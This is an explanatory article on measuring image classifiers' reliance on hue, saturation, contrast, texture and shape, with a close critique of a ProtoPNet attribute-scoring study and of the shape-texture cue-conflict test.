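# How much hue, saturation, contrast, texture and shape drive an image classifier's decisions

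## Visual attributes and what it means for a classifier to depend on them

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as species of bird or kinds of household object. Most current classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts millions of numbers inside the network, using labelled pictures, until its outputs match the labels. Two designs dominate the research on how these networks work. A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes small filters over the image, layer after layer, while a vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. Researchers commonly train both on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network's accuracy measures how often it is right, but not whether it relied on colour, surface pattern or outline. Researchers have tried to measure this reliance, mostly by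 altering one aspect of a picture and recording how the output changes.

### Class scores, probabilities and heat maps

A picture enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue light. Out comes one number per class, the class score, which can be any size, positive or negative. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_c$ is the score of class $c$, its probability is

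$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

so that all the probabilities are positive and add up to one. With two classes scored 2.2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10.

The most familiar way to explain a single output is a heat map laid over the picture. The saliency map, which Simonyan and colleagues introduced in 2014, uses the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, or how steeply the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. These maps tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM, which the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes alongside saliency maps, uses a late layer of the network instead. That layer consists of channels, each a coarse map of where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each channel, averages it over the map to get one weight per channel, computes the weighted sum of the channels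 and keeps the positive part.

A heat map marks the places in an image that influenced a classifier's decision, but not which attributes of those places mattered. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bird that a network labelled "Northern Flicker", a kind of woodpecker. The heat map highlighted the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but did not show whether their colour, their shape or both determined the label. Maps for other birds were little more informative, because they almost always highlighted the head or upper body, whatever the species. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) makes the same complaint: people must guess what the model picked up in the highlighted region, and they can guess wrong.

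Some attributes, such as overall colour and contrast, belong to the image as a whole, so a saliency map cannot show them by highlighting a region. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people which features a CNN was sensitive to when it recognised cats and horses. Of the features named by participants who saw saliency maps, 83.9% were things a map could highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% for participants who saw no maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that the maps may lead people to neglect properties of the whole image even when those properties matter.

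To address this, Achtibat and colleagues traced a decision back to individual channels and showed, for each channel, example pictures in which it mattered most. A person can then name the channel "red spot" or "dots", though Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the naming is subjective. In attribute scoring, the researcher instead chooses a short list of attributes beforehand and measures each one.

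### Five attributes

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, chose hue, saturation, contrast, texture and shape as their visual attributes. They took most of the list from research on how people read charts, and added texture because, according to neuroscience, it plays a role in recognising natural objects. They left out size, position and angle, reasoning that suitably trained CNNs respond much the same when these change. Other studies treat hue and saturation together as colour.

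Hue and saturation have standard definitions in the HSV colour space (hue, saturation, value), a rearrangement of red, green and blue that dates from computer graphics in the 1970s. Let $R$, $G$ and $B$ run from 0 to 1, let $M$ be the largest of the three and $m$ the smallest. Then value is $M$, and saturation is

$$S = \frac{M-m}{M}$$

which is 0 for any grey and 1 when at least one of the three lights is off. (For pure black, where the fraction has no value, the convention is 0.) Hue is an angle on the colour circle, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. For a pixel in which blue is the largest component it is

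$$H = 60^\circ \times \left(4 + \frac{R-G}{M-m}\right)$$

and similar formulas cover the other two cases. A blue pixel with values (0.2, 0.4, 0.8) has saturation 0.75 and hue 220°. Turn the hue by 60° and hold the rest fixed, and the pixel becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.8), a purple.

Under the HSV formulas, greys have no hue, and hue angles can't be averaged in the ordinary way, since 359° and 1° are both red but their ordinary average is 180°, which is cyan. A pixel of (0.02, 0, 0) looks black but counts as fully saturated. A bigger problem for experiments is that HSV matches human vision only roughly. Changing the blue pixel above to green, (0.2, 0.8, 0.2), leaves saturation and value the same but raises its grey level under a common television weighting from 0.39 to 0.55. Changing hue this way may therefore also change the pattern of light and dark. This is an off-target change, an effect on attributes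 that the alteration should have left alone.

Contrast concerns that pattern of light and dark. Nauta and colleagues describe it as spatial variation in luminance, luminance being the amount of light weighted by the eye's sensitivity to it. A common measure is the standard deviation of the pixels' luminance,

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(L_i-\bar{L})^2}$$

where $L_i$ is the luminance of pixel $i$ and $\bar{L}$ the average over all $N$ pixels. A picture that is half 0.2 and half 0.8 has a contrast of 0.3. Mix every pixel half and half with the average grey and the two levels become 0.35 and 0.65, with a contrast of 0.15. Here too there is a side effect: the same mixing takes the blue pixel's saturation from 0.75 down to 0.46.

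These three definitions are exact. Once a researcher has named the colour space and which of the several contrast formulas they used, anyone with the same picture gets the same number.

Texture is hard to define and to separate from shape. *A survey of exemplar-based texture synthesis* (2017), which covers programs that generate more of a texture from a sample, finds no complete mathematical theory of texture and observes that each method uses its own definition. *Design Characterization for Black-and-White Textures in Visualization* (2023) describes an older approach that builds a texture from elements and rules for placing them, as with evenly spaced parallel lines. But each element is itself a small shape. A tree's leaves are many shapes from close up and one texture from a distance, and *Graph entropies in texture segmentation of images* (2015) concludes from cases like this that the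 border between shape and texture depends on the model one adopts.

Studies of classifiers define texture and shape by convention, and the conventions differ. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) defines texture as repetitive pattern, rapid local variation and fine surface detail. It defines shape as the arrangement of contours, either global (the object's outline) or local (the form of its parts). *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines texture as a pattern that keeps repeating within patches of various sizes, as in a honeycomb, and shape as geometric structure that does not repeat. It also counts both outline and parts as shape. For example, an iPod and a comic book have much the same rectangular outline but differ in their local structure. The two conventions agree in most cases, but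 a single thin scar on a whale's flank would probably count as texture under the first and shape under the second, because it is fine surface detail that does not repeat.

The operation used to remove an attribute largely determines what that attribute means in an experiment. If an experimenter removes texture by blurring, then texture means whatever the blur took out, including the sharpness of thin contours. Numerical checks of what the operation preserved help, but they have limits. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) shifted a picture sideways by five pixels. Two standard measures of shape preservation fell substantially, although the shift changes no object's shape in any ordinary sense.

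### Altering one attribute and taking the difference

The basic measurement is simple. Run the model on a picture and note the output. Change one attribute, leave the others as they were as far as possible, run the model again, and subtract. The deliberate change is a perturbation. In symbols, if $p_c(x)$ is the probability of class $c$ for picture $x$, and $T_a$ is the perturbation of attribute $a$, the attribute score is

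$$s_a(x) = p_c(x) - p_c(T_a(x))$$

Nauta and colleagues illustrate the idea with a blue bird whose hue they shift until it is purple. Suppose a classifier gives the original photograph a probability of 0.90 for the correct species and the purple version 0.55. The hue score is 0.35. If a mild blur meant to remove texture lowers the probability only to 0.88, the texture score is 0.02, and hue appears to have mattered far more for this picture. (Nauta and colleagues themselves measured similarity to a prototype, a patch of a training image that the model compares with patches of new images, where this example uses a probability.)

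The figure of 0.35 is specific to this change of hue, and a smaller shift would probably have given a smaller number. It also combines the effects of removing blue and adding purple. Most of the lost probability may have gone to some purple species, in which case the model was responding to the new colour as well as to the absence of the old one. Converting the image to greyscale would have removed the blue without adding another colour. A purple specimen of a blue species may also be unlike anything in the training pictures. Nauta and colleagues kept their alterations modest because extreme ones can make the network behave erratically.

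The choice of output also matters, because differences in probability understate an attribute's effect on pictures about which the model is very confident. In a model with two classes, a fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.55 means that the gap between the two class scores shrank by about 2. If the probability had started at 0.999, the same change in the gap would have lowered it only to about 0.993, giving a hue score of 0.006.

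A local score is an attribute score for one picture, like the 0.35 for the bird. It helps explain the classifier's output for that picture but may not apply to others. A global score describes a class, a prototype or a whole model. It is usually an average of local scores over many pictures, and how they are averaged can change the result.

### Information, reliance and preference

"Does colour matter?" can mean at least three things, and studies that seem to contradict each other have sometimes answered different ones.

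We can ask how much colour reveals about an image's class without involving a model. The answer depends on which classes have to be told apart. In *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* (2022), Ge and colleagues picked three subsets of ImageNet by hand. The classes in the first are easy to tell apart by shape and hard to tell apart otherwise. The second and third subsets were chosen in the same way for texture and colour.

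A classifier's dependence on a visual attribute can mean how much a given model uses that attribute. The usual measure is reliance, the fall in the model's performance when an experimenter removes the attribute from ordinary pictures. Dependence can also mean cue preference, which is about which attribute determines the model's answer when two attributes in a picture point to different classes, such as the shape of a boat with the texture of a chair.

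Different ways of measuring a classifier's dependence on an attribute can give very different results, as an invented model that separates tomatoes from lemons shows. Either colour or outline is enough to tell the two fruits apart, and the model adds the evidence from both, with colour worth 3 points of class score and outline worth 2. An ordinary tomato therefore leads by 5 points and gets a probability of 0.993. In greyscale the lead is 2 points and the probability 0.88, and with the outline scrambled the lead is 3 points and the probability 0.95. The model still classifies the image as a tomato in both cases, so reliance measured by the fall in accuracy is zero for both colour and shape, although the model uses both. The attribute scores do detect this use, because the probability falls by 0.11 without colour and by 0.04 without the outline. If the tomato is yellow, colour favours "lemon"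 by 3 points and outline favours "tomato" by 2, so the model classifies it as a lemon. The model thus gives colour more weight when the two conflict, even though it can classify ordinary tomatoes without colour.

A small second classifier can be trained to read an attribute off the activity of one layer, but its success is only weak evidence that the network uses that attribute to classify. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tried this with ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). From a late layer they could recover a picture's texture 80.9% of the time and its shape 66.2% of the time, although the network's answers mostly followed texture when the two conflicted. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, also found most of the shape information in the last few layers of a CNN, and objected that earlier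 conflict tests had examined only the final answer. So a network can represent shape and still classify by texture. An attribute can even be readable without training: *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that colour could be read perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early CNN, before the network had been trained.

Measures of reliance and preference both have weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues point out that a fall in accuracy reflects both how much the model relied on an attribute and how much information about the class the perturbation destroyed, so a large fall may only mean that the perturbation was severe. Burgert and colleagues argue that a model can prefer an attribute in an artificial conflict picture because it is more conspicuous there, yet depend on something else in ordinary photographs. Preference is also usually reported as a ratio, which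 hides how often the model identifies either attribute. Kim and colleagues compare a model that identifies the shape in 8% of conflict pictures and the texture in 2% with another that manages 80% and 20%. Both get the same shape preference, even though the first rarely identifies either attribute.

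## Scoring five attributes of bird prototypes by altering the image

Nauta and colleagues measured the before-and-after difference inside a network, at a step that people can inspect. The network, ProtoPNet (Prototypical Part Network), classifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with prototypes. The scores therefore measure how much similarity to a prototype a photograph loses when one attribute changes, rather than a loss of accuracy or a preference between conflicting attributes.

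The study exists in two versions with the same title. For the second, which has their final method, Nauta and colleagues changed the settings of all five perturbations, changed how they averaged the scores, and retrained the network. The first version is still useful because some findings changed along with the settings.

### How ProtoPNet compares a bird with its prototypes

Chen and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That* (2018). It compares parts of an image with prototypes, which are typical patches, and learns these prototypes together with its visual features. Earlier programs made similar comparisons, but they extracted features by a fixed procedure and learned the patches in a separate step.

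A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels first passes through an ordinary CNN. Nauta and colleagues used DenseNet-121, which had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. It turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding 128 numbers. Researchers call such numbers latent, because training produces them and nobody assigns them a meaning. A prototype is also a list of 128 numbers. If $z$ is the list in one cell and $p$ is the prototype, the squared distance between them is

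$$d = \sum_{m=1}^{128}(z_m - p_m)^2$$

The network computes this for all 49 cells and keeps the smallest value, which belongs to the patch most like the prototype. It then converts that distance into a similarity,

$$g = \log\left(\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number that prevents division by zero. With natural logarithms and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a perfect match has a similarity of 9.21. At $d = 0.1$ the similarity is 2.40, at $d = 2$ it is 0.41, and it approaches zero as the distance grows.

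A final layer multiplies each similarity by a learned weight, adds up the results for each class and applies the softmax. Nauta and colleagues trained the network on Caltech-UCSD Birds, which has about 60 photographs of each of 200 species. The network had 10 prototypes per species, or 2,000 in total.

One training step replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from the training photographs. Each prototype then corresponds to part of a real photograph, so people can view it as a picture. The software can crop that part and display it beside the matching part of a new photograph.

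The display doesn't show why the two parts match. In an example from Nauta and colleagues, a person looking at the two crops can't tell whether a prototype cut from a photograph of a white pelican stands for a white neck, an orange beak or a beak of a particular shape.

### The five perturbations

Nauta and colleagues wanted a program to alter the photographs because there were thousands of them, too many to alter by hand as psychologists do.

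| Attribute | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Mix each pixel with the average grey of the picture, setting 0.5 | Same operation, setting 0.45 |
| Saturation | Mix each pixel with its own grey equivalent, setting 0.5 | Same operation, setting 0.7 |
| Hue | Turn the hue on the colour circle, setting 0.5 (180°) | Same operation, setting 0.1 (36°) |
| Shape | Cut the picture into 25 horizontal stripes and shift part of each sideways | Bend the picture along a sine wave |
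| Texture | Non-local means denoising, strength 10 | Same operation, strength 4 |

The first three operations come from PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. The following examples assume that the revised settings are fixed amounts. A contrast setting of 0.45 keeps 45% of each pixel and takes the rest from the picture's average grey, which reduces the standard deviation of luminance to 45% of its original value. A saturation setting of 0.7 keeps 70% of each pixel and takes the rest from that pixel's own grey. This would reduce the saturation of the blue pixel (0.2, 0.4, 0.8) from 0.75 to about 0.62. A hue setting of 0.1 would move the same pixel a tenth of the way around the colour circle, from 220° to 256°, a bluish violet. The first version's half-turn would have made it orange.

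However, the settings may not have been fixed amounts. Nauta and colleagues used PyTorch's *ColorJitter*, which uses a single number to set a range and draws the actual factor from it at random. With a contrast setting of 0.45, the factor can be anything from 0.55 to 1.45, so half the draws would raise the contrast. The saturation factor would range from 0.3 to 1.7. The hue would shift by up to 36° in either direction, and by less than 9° in a quarter of cases. To get the same change every time, a programmer has to pass an equal minimum and maximum.

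In the first version, Nauta and colleagues describe fixed operations in words, such as averaging a picture with its grey version and adding 180° to every hue. But they report each setting as a single number, which could be either a fixed factor or the range for a random draw. The difference matters most for local scores. With random draws, the same bird could get a hue score near zero on one run and a large one on the next. Global scores would be steadier, because the draws average out over thousands of photographs, but a contrast score would then mix the effect of less contrast with the effect of more. The revision raised the saturation setting from 0.5 to 0.7, which makes the change to the image milder if the number is a fixed factor, but stronger on average if it sets a range.

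To alter shape, the first version divided the image into stripes about 9 pixels high. The program cut each stripe in two at a random height and shifted the upper part by 5 to 10 pixels, alternating between left and right from one stripe to the next. Pixels pushed off one side of the image reappeared on the other. This was meant to distort local shape and preserve global shape, so a high shape score reflects the form of a beak or the edge of a wing bar more than the bird's outline. The cuts probably had off-target effects, since they break up the plumage pattern and create horizontal edges that aren't part of the bird. A sine-wave warp avoids cuts by displacing pixels by a smoothly varying amount, which makes straight contours wavy but also bends fine patterns.

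Nauta and colleagues alter texture with non-local means denoising, which replaces each pixel with an average over other pixels whose surroundings look similar. Small irregular variations cancel out, while edges remain because the pixels along an edge have similar surroundings. At a higher strength, the average also includes pixels with less similar surroundings, which smooths the image more. They chose the method because it blurs the fine texture of plumage but preserves the overall shape.

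Averaging is an odd way to remove texture when texture is defined as repeated pattern. In a regular pattern of bold dots, every dot resembles the others, so averaging should leave much of the pattern in place. The method works best on faint, irregular detail. A low texture score may therefore mean that the network ignores faint detail, but it is not good evidence that the network ignores bold spots or stripes.

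### Choosing the strength of each change

If the hue change were strong and the blur barely visible, hue would look important whatever the network had learned. In the first version, Nauta and colleagues checked for this by looking at the scores afterwards. The median global score was close to zero for all five attributes, which they took to confirm that the perturbations were of similar strength. They reasoned that a contrast change that turned every picture black would have made contrast look important everywhere.

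That reasoning rules out little besides an extremely strong perturbation. The median is also zero if the perturbation is too weak to have any effect, or if it is strong but raises the similarity about as often as it lowers it.

In the revised version, they set the strengths beforehand by adjusting each perturbation until it moved photographs a mean distance of 0.0002 in the network's latent space. The right-hand column of the table lists the resulting settings. This is a clear improvement because another researcher can repeat the procedure with a different network. The 0.0002 target doesn't carry over, since each network has its own latent space. Even within one network, moving photographs the same distance may not make scores for different attributes comparable.

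### From distances to local and global scores

The local score for attribute $i$, prototype $j$ and photograph $k$ is the similarity before the change minus the similarity after it:

$$\phi_{\text{local}}^{i,j,k} = g_{j,k} - \hat{g}_{i,j,k}$$

A positive score means that the altered photograph matches the prototype less well. As defined, the formula compares the patch nearest the prototype in the original with the one nearest it in the altered photograph, and the two patches may be in different places. If a change spoils the match at the bird's head but the wing matches nearly as well as the head did before, the local score stays small.

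Because of the logarithm, the same change in distance changes the local score far more when the match was already close. With natural logarithms and $\epsilon = 0.0001$ again, a hue change that moves the nearest patch from $d = 0.1$ to $d = 0.2$ lowers the similarity from 2.397 to 1.791, a local score of about 0.61. A hue change that moves a patch in another photograph from $d = 2.0$ to $d = 2.1$ lowers the similarity from 0.405 to 0.389, a local score of about 0.016, or 1/38 of the first.

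This suits the purpose up to a point. At $d = 2$ the photograph hardly contains the prototype, so it makes little sense to ask which attribute produced a match.

It causes trouble when the scores are averaged. The first version took the plain mean of the local scores over all 5,994 training photographs. Only about 30 of them show the prototype's own species, and most of the others presumably contain nothing much like the prototype. Changing the hues in a photograph of an unrelated bird can make it more similar to the prototype as easily as less similar. In that version, Nauta and colleagues called an attribute important if its global score was above zero and unimportant if it was below. But a score well below zero means that the change made photographs more similar to the prototype on average, which would not happen if the network ignored the attribute.

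The revised version weights each local score by the original similarity:

$$\phi_{\text{global}}^{i,j} = \frac{\sum_k g_{j,k}\,\phi_{\text{local}}^{i,j,k}}{\sum_k g_{j,k}}$$

Photographs that contain something like the prototype now count for more, so the score describes the prototype where it is at work. In the example with two photographs, the plain mean of 0.61 and 0.016 is 0.31. The weighted mean is

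$$\frac{2.397 \times 0.606 + 0.405 \times 0.016}{2.397 + 0.405} \approx 0.52$$

The weighting changes the mean a lot with two photographs, but it may change it much less with thousands. Suppose that 30 photographs behave like the first one and the remaining 5,964 like the second. The plain mean is then 0.019 and the weighted mean only 0.033, because the 5,964 poor matches still account for 97% of the total weight. Real distances will differ from these invented ones, and photographs further from the prototype than $d = 2$ would weigh less. Still, a global score can be low even when the attribute matters a great deal for the few dozen birds that the prototype was meant to recognise.

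Both scores concern similarity to one prototype, which is a step short of the classification. The final layer only multiplies and adds, so the missing step is easy. If $w_{c,j}$ is the weight of prototype $j$ for class $c$, the perturbation lowers the score of that class by

$$\sum_j w_{c,j}\,\phi_{\text{local}}^{i,j,k}$$

A prototype can have a very high hue score but hardly affect the classifier's answer if its weight is small. Nauta and colleagues list the scores for each prototype separately, which gives 10,000 local scores per photograph (2,000 prototypes times five attributes). They recommend using the local scores to investigate unexpected results and the global scores to get an overview of the model.

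### What the scores showed

The revised network classified 78.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 77.4% for the first network and the 80.2% that Chen and colleagues had reported. Nauta and colleagues suspected that their first network had overfitted, meaning that it had learned details of the training photographs that do not carry over to new ones. The small gap between their accuracy and that of Chen and colleagues probably matters little, because they were interested in the prototypes.

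In the revised version, the global scores for hue, shape and texture varied widely from prototype to prototype. Some prototypes depended heavily on hue, for example, and others hardly at all. The effects of saturation and contrast were small.

The first version grouped texture with saturation and contrast, which had narrow spreads. Nauta and colleagues supported that result with research on charts, which ranks hue and shape above saturation and contrast for conveying information to people. In the revision, they used milder denoising, and the spread for texture was wide. They also changed the weighting, the other perturbations and the network, so it is unclear which change widened the spread. The same researchers, working with the same birds, therefore no longer found that texture has only a moderate influence.

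A white pelican appears in both versions. In the first, Nauta and colleagues concluded that the shape of the beak was important to the match and colour was not. In the revised version, the pelican's scores are 2.25 for hue, 1.01 for shape, 0.75 for texture, 0.59 for saturation and 0.06 for contrast. If the original distance was 0.01, a hue score of 2.25 means that the distance grew about tenfold, while a contrast score of 0.06 means that it grew by only 6 to 7%. The two networks were trained separately and may have learned different pelican prototypes, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other. But if the first explanation were taken as a general account of how ProtoPNet recognises pelicans, it would be wrong about the second network.

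The hue score also doesn't show whether the white, the orange or something else mattered. *LucidPPN* criticizes such scores in general for this, calling statements like "color is important" ambiguous.

Nauta and colleagues focus mostly on prototypes that would mislead a person who saw only the picture. One prototype in the revised version shows webbed feet, and a person would assume it responds to their shape, but it responds to red. Another shows a red eye but responds to stripes.

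The first version has a similar case, a prototype from the Spotted Catbird, a green bird with pale spots. Its global scores showed that texture, contrast and saturation were important and hue was unimportant, even though the prototype looked as if it stood for green. As a check, Nauta and colleagues looked up the test photographs of other species that were most similar to this prototype. What these photographs had in common was dots that stood out sharply from their background, rather than the colour green.

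The agreement between the scores and the unaltered photographs is the strongest evidence in the study, because there would be no reason to expect it if the scores were an artefact of the denoising or the half-turn in hue. But it covers only one prototype, which was chosen because it was surprising. Checking a few hundred prototypes drawn at random would have shown how often the scores and the best-matching photographs agree.

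### Prototypes that are nearly the same

ProtoPNet often learns several prototypes that show the same part of the same species. In the first version, 82 of the 2,000 prototypes were exact copies of another. Nauta and colleagues wondered whether the near-copies depended on different attributes and so complemented one another.

Nauta and colleagues compared all 9,000 pairs of prototypes within the same species (45 pairs in each of the 200) and picked out the 194 pairs that lay less than 0.15 apart in latent space without being identical. For each pair, they measured the distance between the two prototypes' lists of five global scores. This distance averaged 0.119 over all pairs and 0.013 over the close ones. In the revised version, they repeated the comparison with 93 pairs of near-identical prototypes and again found similar scores. They concluded that many prototypes are redundant and that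 their method gives consistent and robust explanations.

The first conclusion seems right, but this comparison gives little support to the second, because the result was almost guaranteed. If two prototypes are 0.15 apart, their distances to any patch, in the original or altered photographs, can differ by at most 0.15. Their similarities, and therefore their attribute scores, will be nearly the same, except in very close matches, where the logarithm is steep. This would be true even if the perturbations had nothing to do with hue or texture.

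The exceptions among the first version's examples are more informative. In one set of three prototypes from the same species, all showing a similar blue-green part of the bird, one had quite different scores from the other two, though a person would have taken all three for the same prototype. Hue scored as unimportant for all three, which may be correct or may result from plain averaging over thousands of photographs of other birds.

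### Do the scores hold for new photographs?

The global scores come from the training photographs, but people would use them to interpret the network's behaviour on new ones. The revised version therefore also computes the global scores from the test photographs and compares the two sets with Welch's t-test. Nauta and colleagues report tiny p-values and take them to show no difference between the sets.

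A tiny p-value from this test indicates the opposite. In Welch's test, the p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two groups have the same mean, so a tiny value means the data fit badly with equal means. The p-values may come from another test or be misreported, but as reported they count against the claim.

The test results are only weak evidence against the scores carrying over to new photographs, because with 2,000 prototypes in each group the test detects differences too small to matter. A difference in means of 0.15 standard deviations would be hard to see in a plot, but it gives a p-value of about two in a million. The scores may well carry over closely enough to be useful, though the test can't establish that.

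A real difference is also plausible. Every prototype is a patch of a training photograph, and an overfitted network will tend to place training photographs closer to the prototypes than test photographs. Closer matches produce larger local scores through the logarithm, so the training photographs should give somewhat higher global scores. However, a network that relied on the same attributes in both sets would still rank the prototypes in much the same way.

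An equivalence test could support the claim. The researcher first decides how large a difference would be harmless, say 0.05, then runs two one-sided tests to check whether the mean difference is reliably below 0.05 and above −0.05. Small p-values in both would be evidence that the means are close enough. The same 2,000 prototypes have a score in each set, so the test should also be paired, unlike Welch's test, which treats the two sets as unrelated groups.

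Equal mean scores on the training and test photographs would not be enough, because people read the scores one prototype at a time. Suppose prototype A has a hue score of 0.6 on the training photographs and 0.1 on the test photographs, and prototype B has the reverse. The means are identical, yet both explanations are wrong for new birds. Plotting each prototype's test score against its training score, and reporting the typical gap, would show directly how well individual scores carry over. The data for this already exist, with 2,000 pairs of scores for each of the five attributes.

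A smaller problem is that the network may have been trained on some of the test photographs. Nauta and colleagues note that Caltech-UCSD Birds overlaps somewhat with ImageNet, on which DenseNet-121 was pretrained.

### What the prototype pictures add to the confusion

Calling a prototype "webbed feet" or "red eye" assumes that the picture shows the part of the photograph the prototype responds to. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues give reason to doubt this in a later paper, *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2024). They argue that the heat maps of ProtoPNet and the networks derived from it are misleading because the prototypes correspond to the entire image, not to a part of it.

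If so, the misleading prototypes have a second possible explanation. The webbed-feet prototype may respond to red because the network responds to the colour of the feet rather than their form, as Nauta and colleagues suggest. Or the red may be elsewhere on the bird, in which case the crop is wrong and the feet have little effect on the prototype's response. The attribute scores cannot distinguish between these explanations because each perturbation alters the whole photograph. The scores don't depend on the crop either, so they could be accurate even if the crop is wrong. Altering only the feet, or everything except the feet, would help show which explanation is right.

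The background could contribute to the scores in the same way, but probably only slightly, because Nauta and colleagues cropped each photograph to a box around the bird before training.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, trace the problem to the similarity measure itself. They describe a semantic gap in prototype networks, where things that are similar in latent space may not look similar to a person. Attribute scores try to describe that gap without closing it. Nauta (2023) later tried to close it in *PIP-Net*, which presents a network whose prototypes correlate with object parts that people had labelled, even though the network was trained without those labels. People should need attribute scores less to understand these prototypes, although a part can still match by colour or by shape.

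### The limits that the study states, and the missing user study

Nauta and colleagues acknowledge two limits. The first is computing time, since every photograph has to go through the network five more times, once for each attribute. The global scores require nearly 30,000 altered photographs, which is a modest amount of computing for a network of this size. The second, more serious limit is that the scores treat the five attributes as separate. Denoising a photograph to weaken its texture can also affect shape, and the study does not establish how large such effects are. It could have begun to do so by measuring what each perturbation did to the other four attributes, at least for hue, saturation and contrast, which have exact definitions.

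They also had no ground truth for checking whether an explanation matched what the network relied on because, they write, the network is a black box. They ran no user study either, arguing that users cannot say what a model finds important.

That argument has considerable merit. A person who sees a green patch will probably say that green matters, and the scores are most useful when that person is wrong. Participants rating the explanations for plausibility would probably have given the catbird's a low rating whether or not it was correct. Agreement with human judgment would have shown that the scores are unsurprising, not that they describe the network.

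Nauta and colleagues also claim that their explanations improve simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output from the image and the explanation. A study could test this by showing participants a prototype and two new photographs, then asking which photograph the network rates as more similar to the prototype. Half of the participants would also see the attribute scores, and the network's own similarity ratings would determine the correct answers. If the participants with scores did no better than the rest, that would be evidence against the claim, even if every score were accurate.

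Artificial birds could provide a ground truth for these scores. A researcher could train ProtoPNet on birds that are identical except in hue, so that only hue can separate the classes, and then check whether hue gets the highest score. Repeating this for the other four attributes would show which perturbations measure the attribute they are meant to, and how much the other attributes score when they should not matter.

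## Images that set shape against texture

Nauta and colleagues blurred a bird's plumage, but its outline still belonged to the same species. In the best-known test of shape and texture, the two belong to different classes, and the test records which one the model's prediction matches. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) introduced this cue-conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* to settle a disagreement over whether CNNs rely more on shape or texture. Many researchers assumed that CNNs combine edges into parts and parts into whole objects, but CNNs could still recognise photographs with scrambled shapes and did badly on sketches.

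Geirhos and colleagues first tried black silhouettes and line drawings, which people recognised much better than the networks did. But the networks had been trained on photographs, so they may have failed on line drawings only because the drawings were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore wanted pictures that kept the statistics of natural images but whose shape and texture indicated different objects.

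### Giving a cat the skin of an elephant

They made these pictures by style transfer, which redraws one image in the manner of another. The method uses a trained CNN to describe both images. It describes the content of the first by how active each channel is at each position in a late layer. It describes the style of the second by how strongly pairs of channels are active together, added up over all positions:

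$$G_{ij}=\sum_n F_{i,n}F_{j,n}$$

Here $F_{i,n}$ is the activity of channel $i$ at position $n$. Because $G$ sums over positions, it records which patterns occur together but not where. A program then adjusts the pixels of a new picture, step by step, until its content resembles that of a cat photograph and its style that of a close-up of elephant skin. The resulting picture shows a cat with grey, wrinkled skin in place of fur.

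ResNet-50 gave one such cat a 63.9% probability of being an "Indian elephant", 26.4% an "indri" (a lemur) and 9.6% a "black swan", leaving almost no probability for any kind of cat. It had given the original photograph a 71.1% probability of being a "tabby cat".

The full test used 16 categories: five animals, five vehicles and six objects such as bottles, clocks and ovens. Each category supplied three textures and ten photographs of objects on a white background. The texture was usually skin or fur for animals, and for most manufactured things it was many of the same object side by side, such as bottles. Geirhos and colleagues replaced any source picture that any of their four networks misclassified. They made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all, and left out the 80 in which the two categories were the same.

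Ten people saw the same images. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern to cut short further visual processing. The participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. Geirhos and colleagues told them to choose the category they saw and said there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers mapped ImageNet's 1,000 classes to the same 16 categories, so "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

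### The share of shape decisions

Let $n_s$ be the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture. The share of shape decisions, which most papers call shape bias, is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

The calculation excludes answers that match neither cue, so a model that rarely recognises either cue can score the same as one that usually does. The share can also rise when a model gets worse, as in this example of three invented models, each tested on 1,200 conflict images.

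| Model | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Share of shape decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 264 | 936 | 0 | 22% |
| B | 264 | 264 | 672 | 50% |
| C (guesses at random) | 75 | 75 | 1,050 | 50% |

If a new training method turned A into B, the score would more than double even though the model gave no more shape answers, because it would only have become worse at recognising textures. C recognises neither shapes nor textures and also scores 50%, so damaging a network that relies mainly on texture can look like progress toward using shape.

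Kim and colleagues progressively reduced the precision of the numbers inside ResNets from 32 bits to 2. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell, while the share of shape decisions on the conflict images rose. A likely explanation is that the networks were guessing more often.

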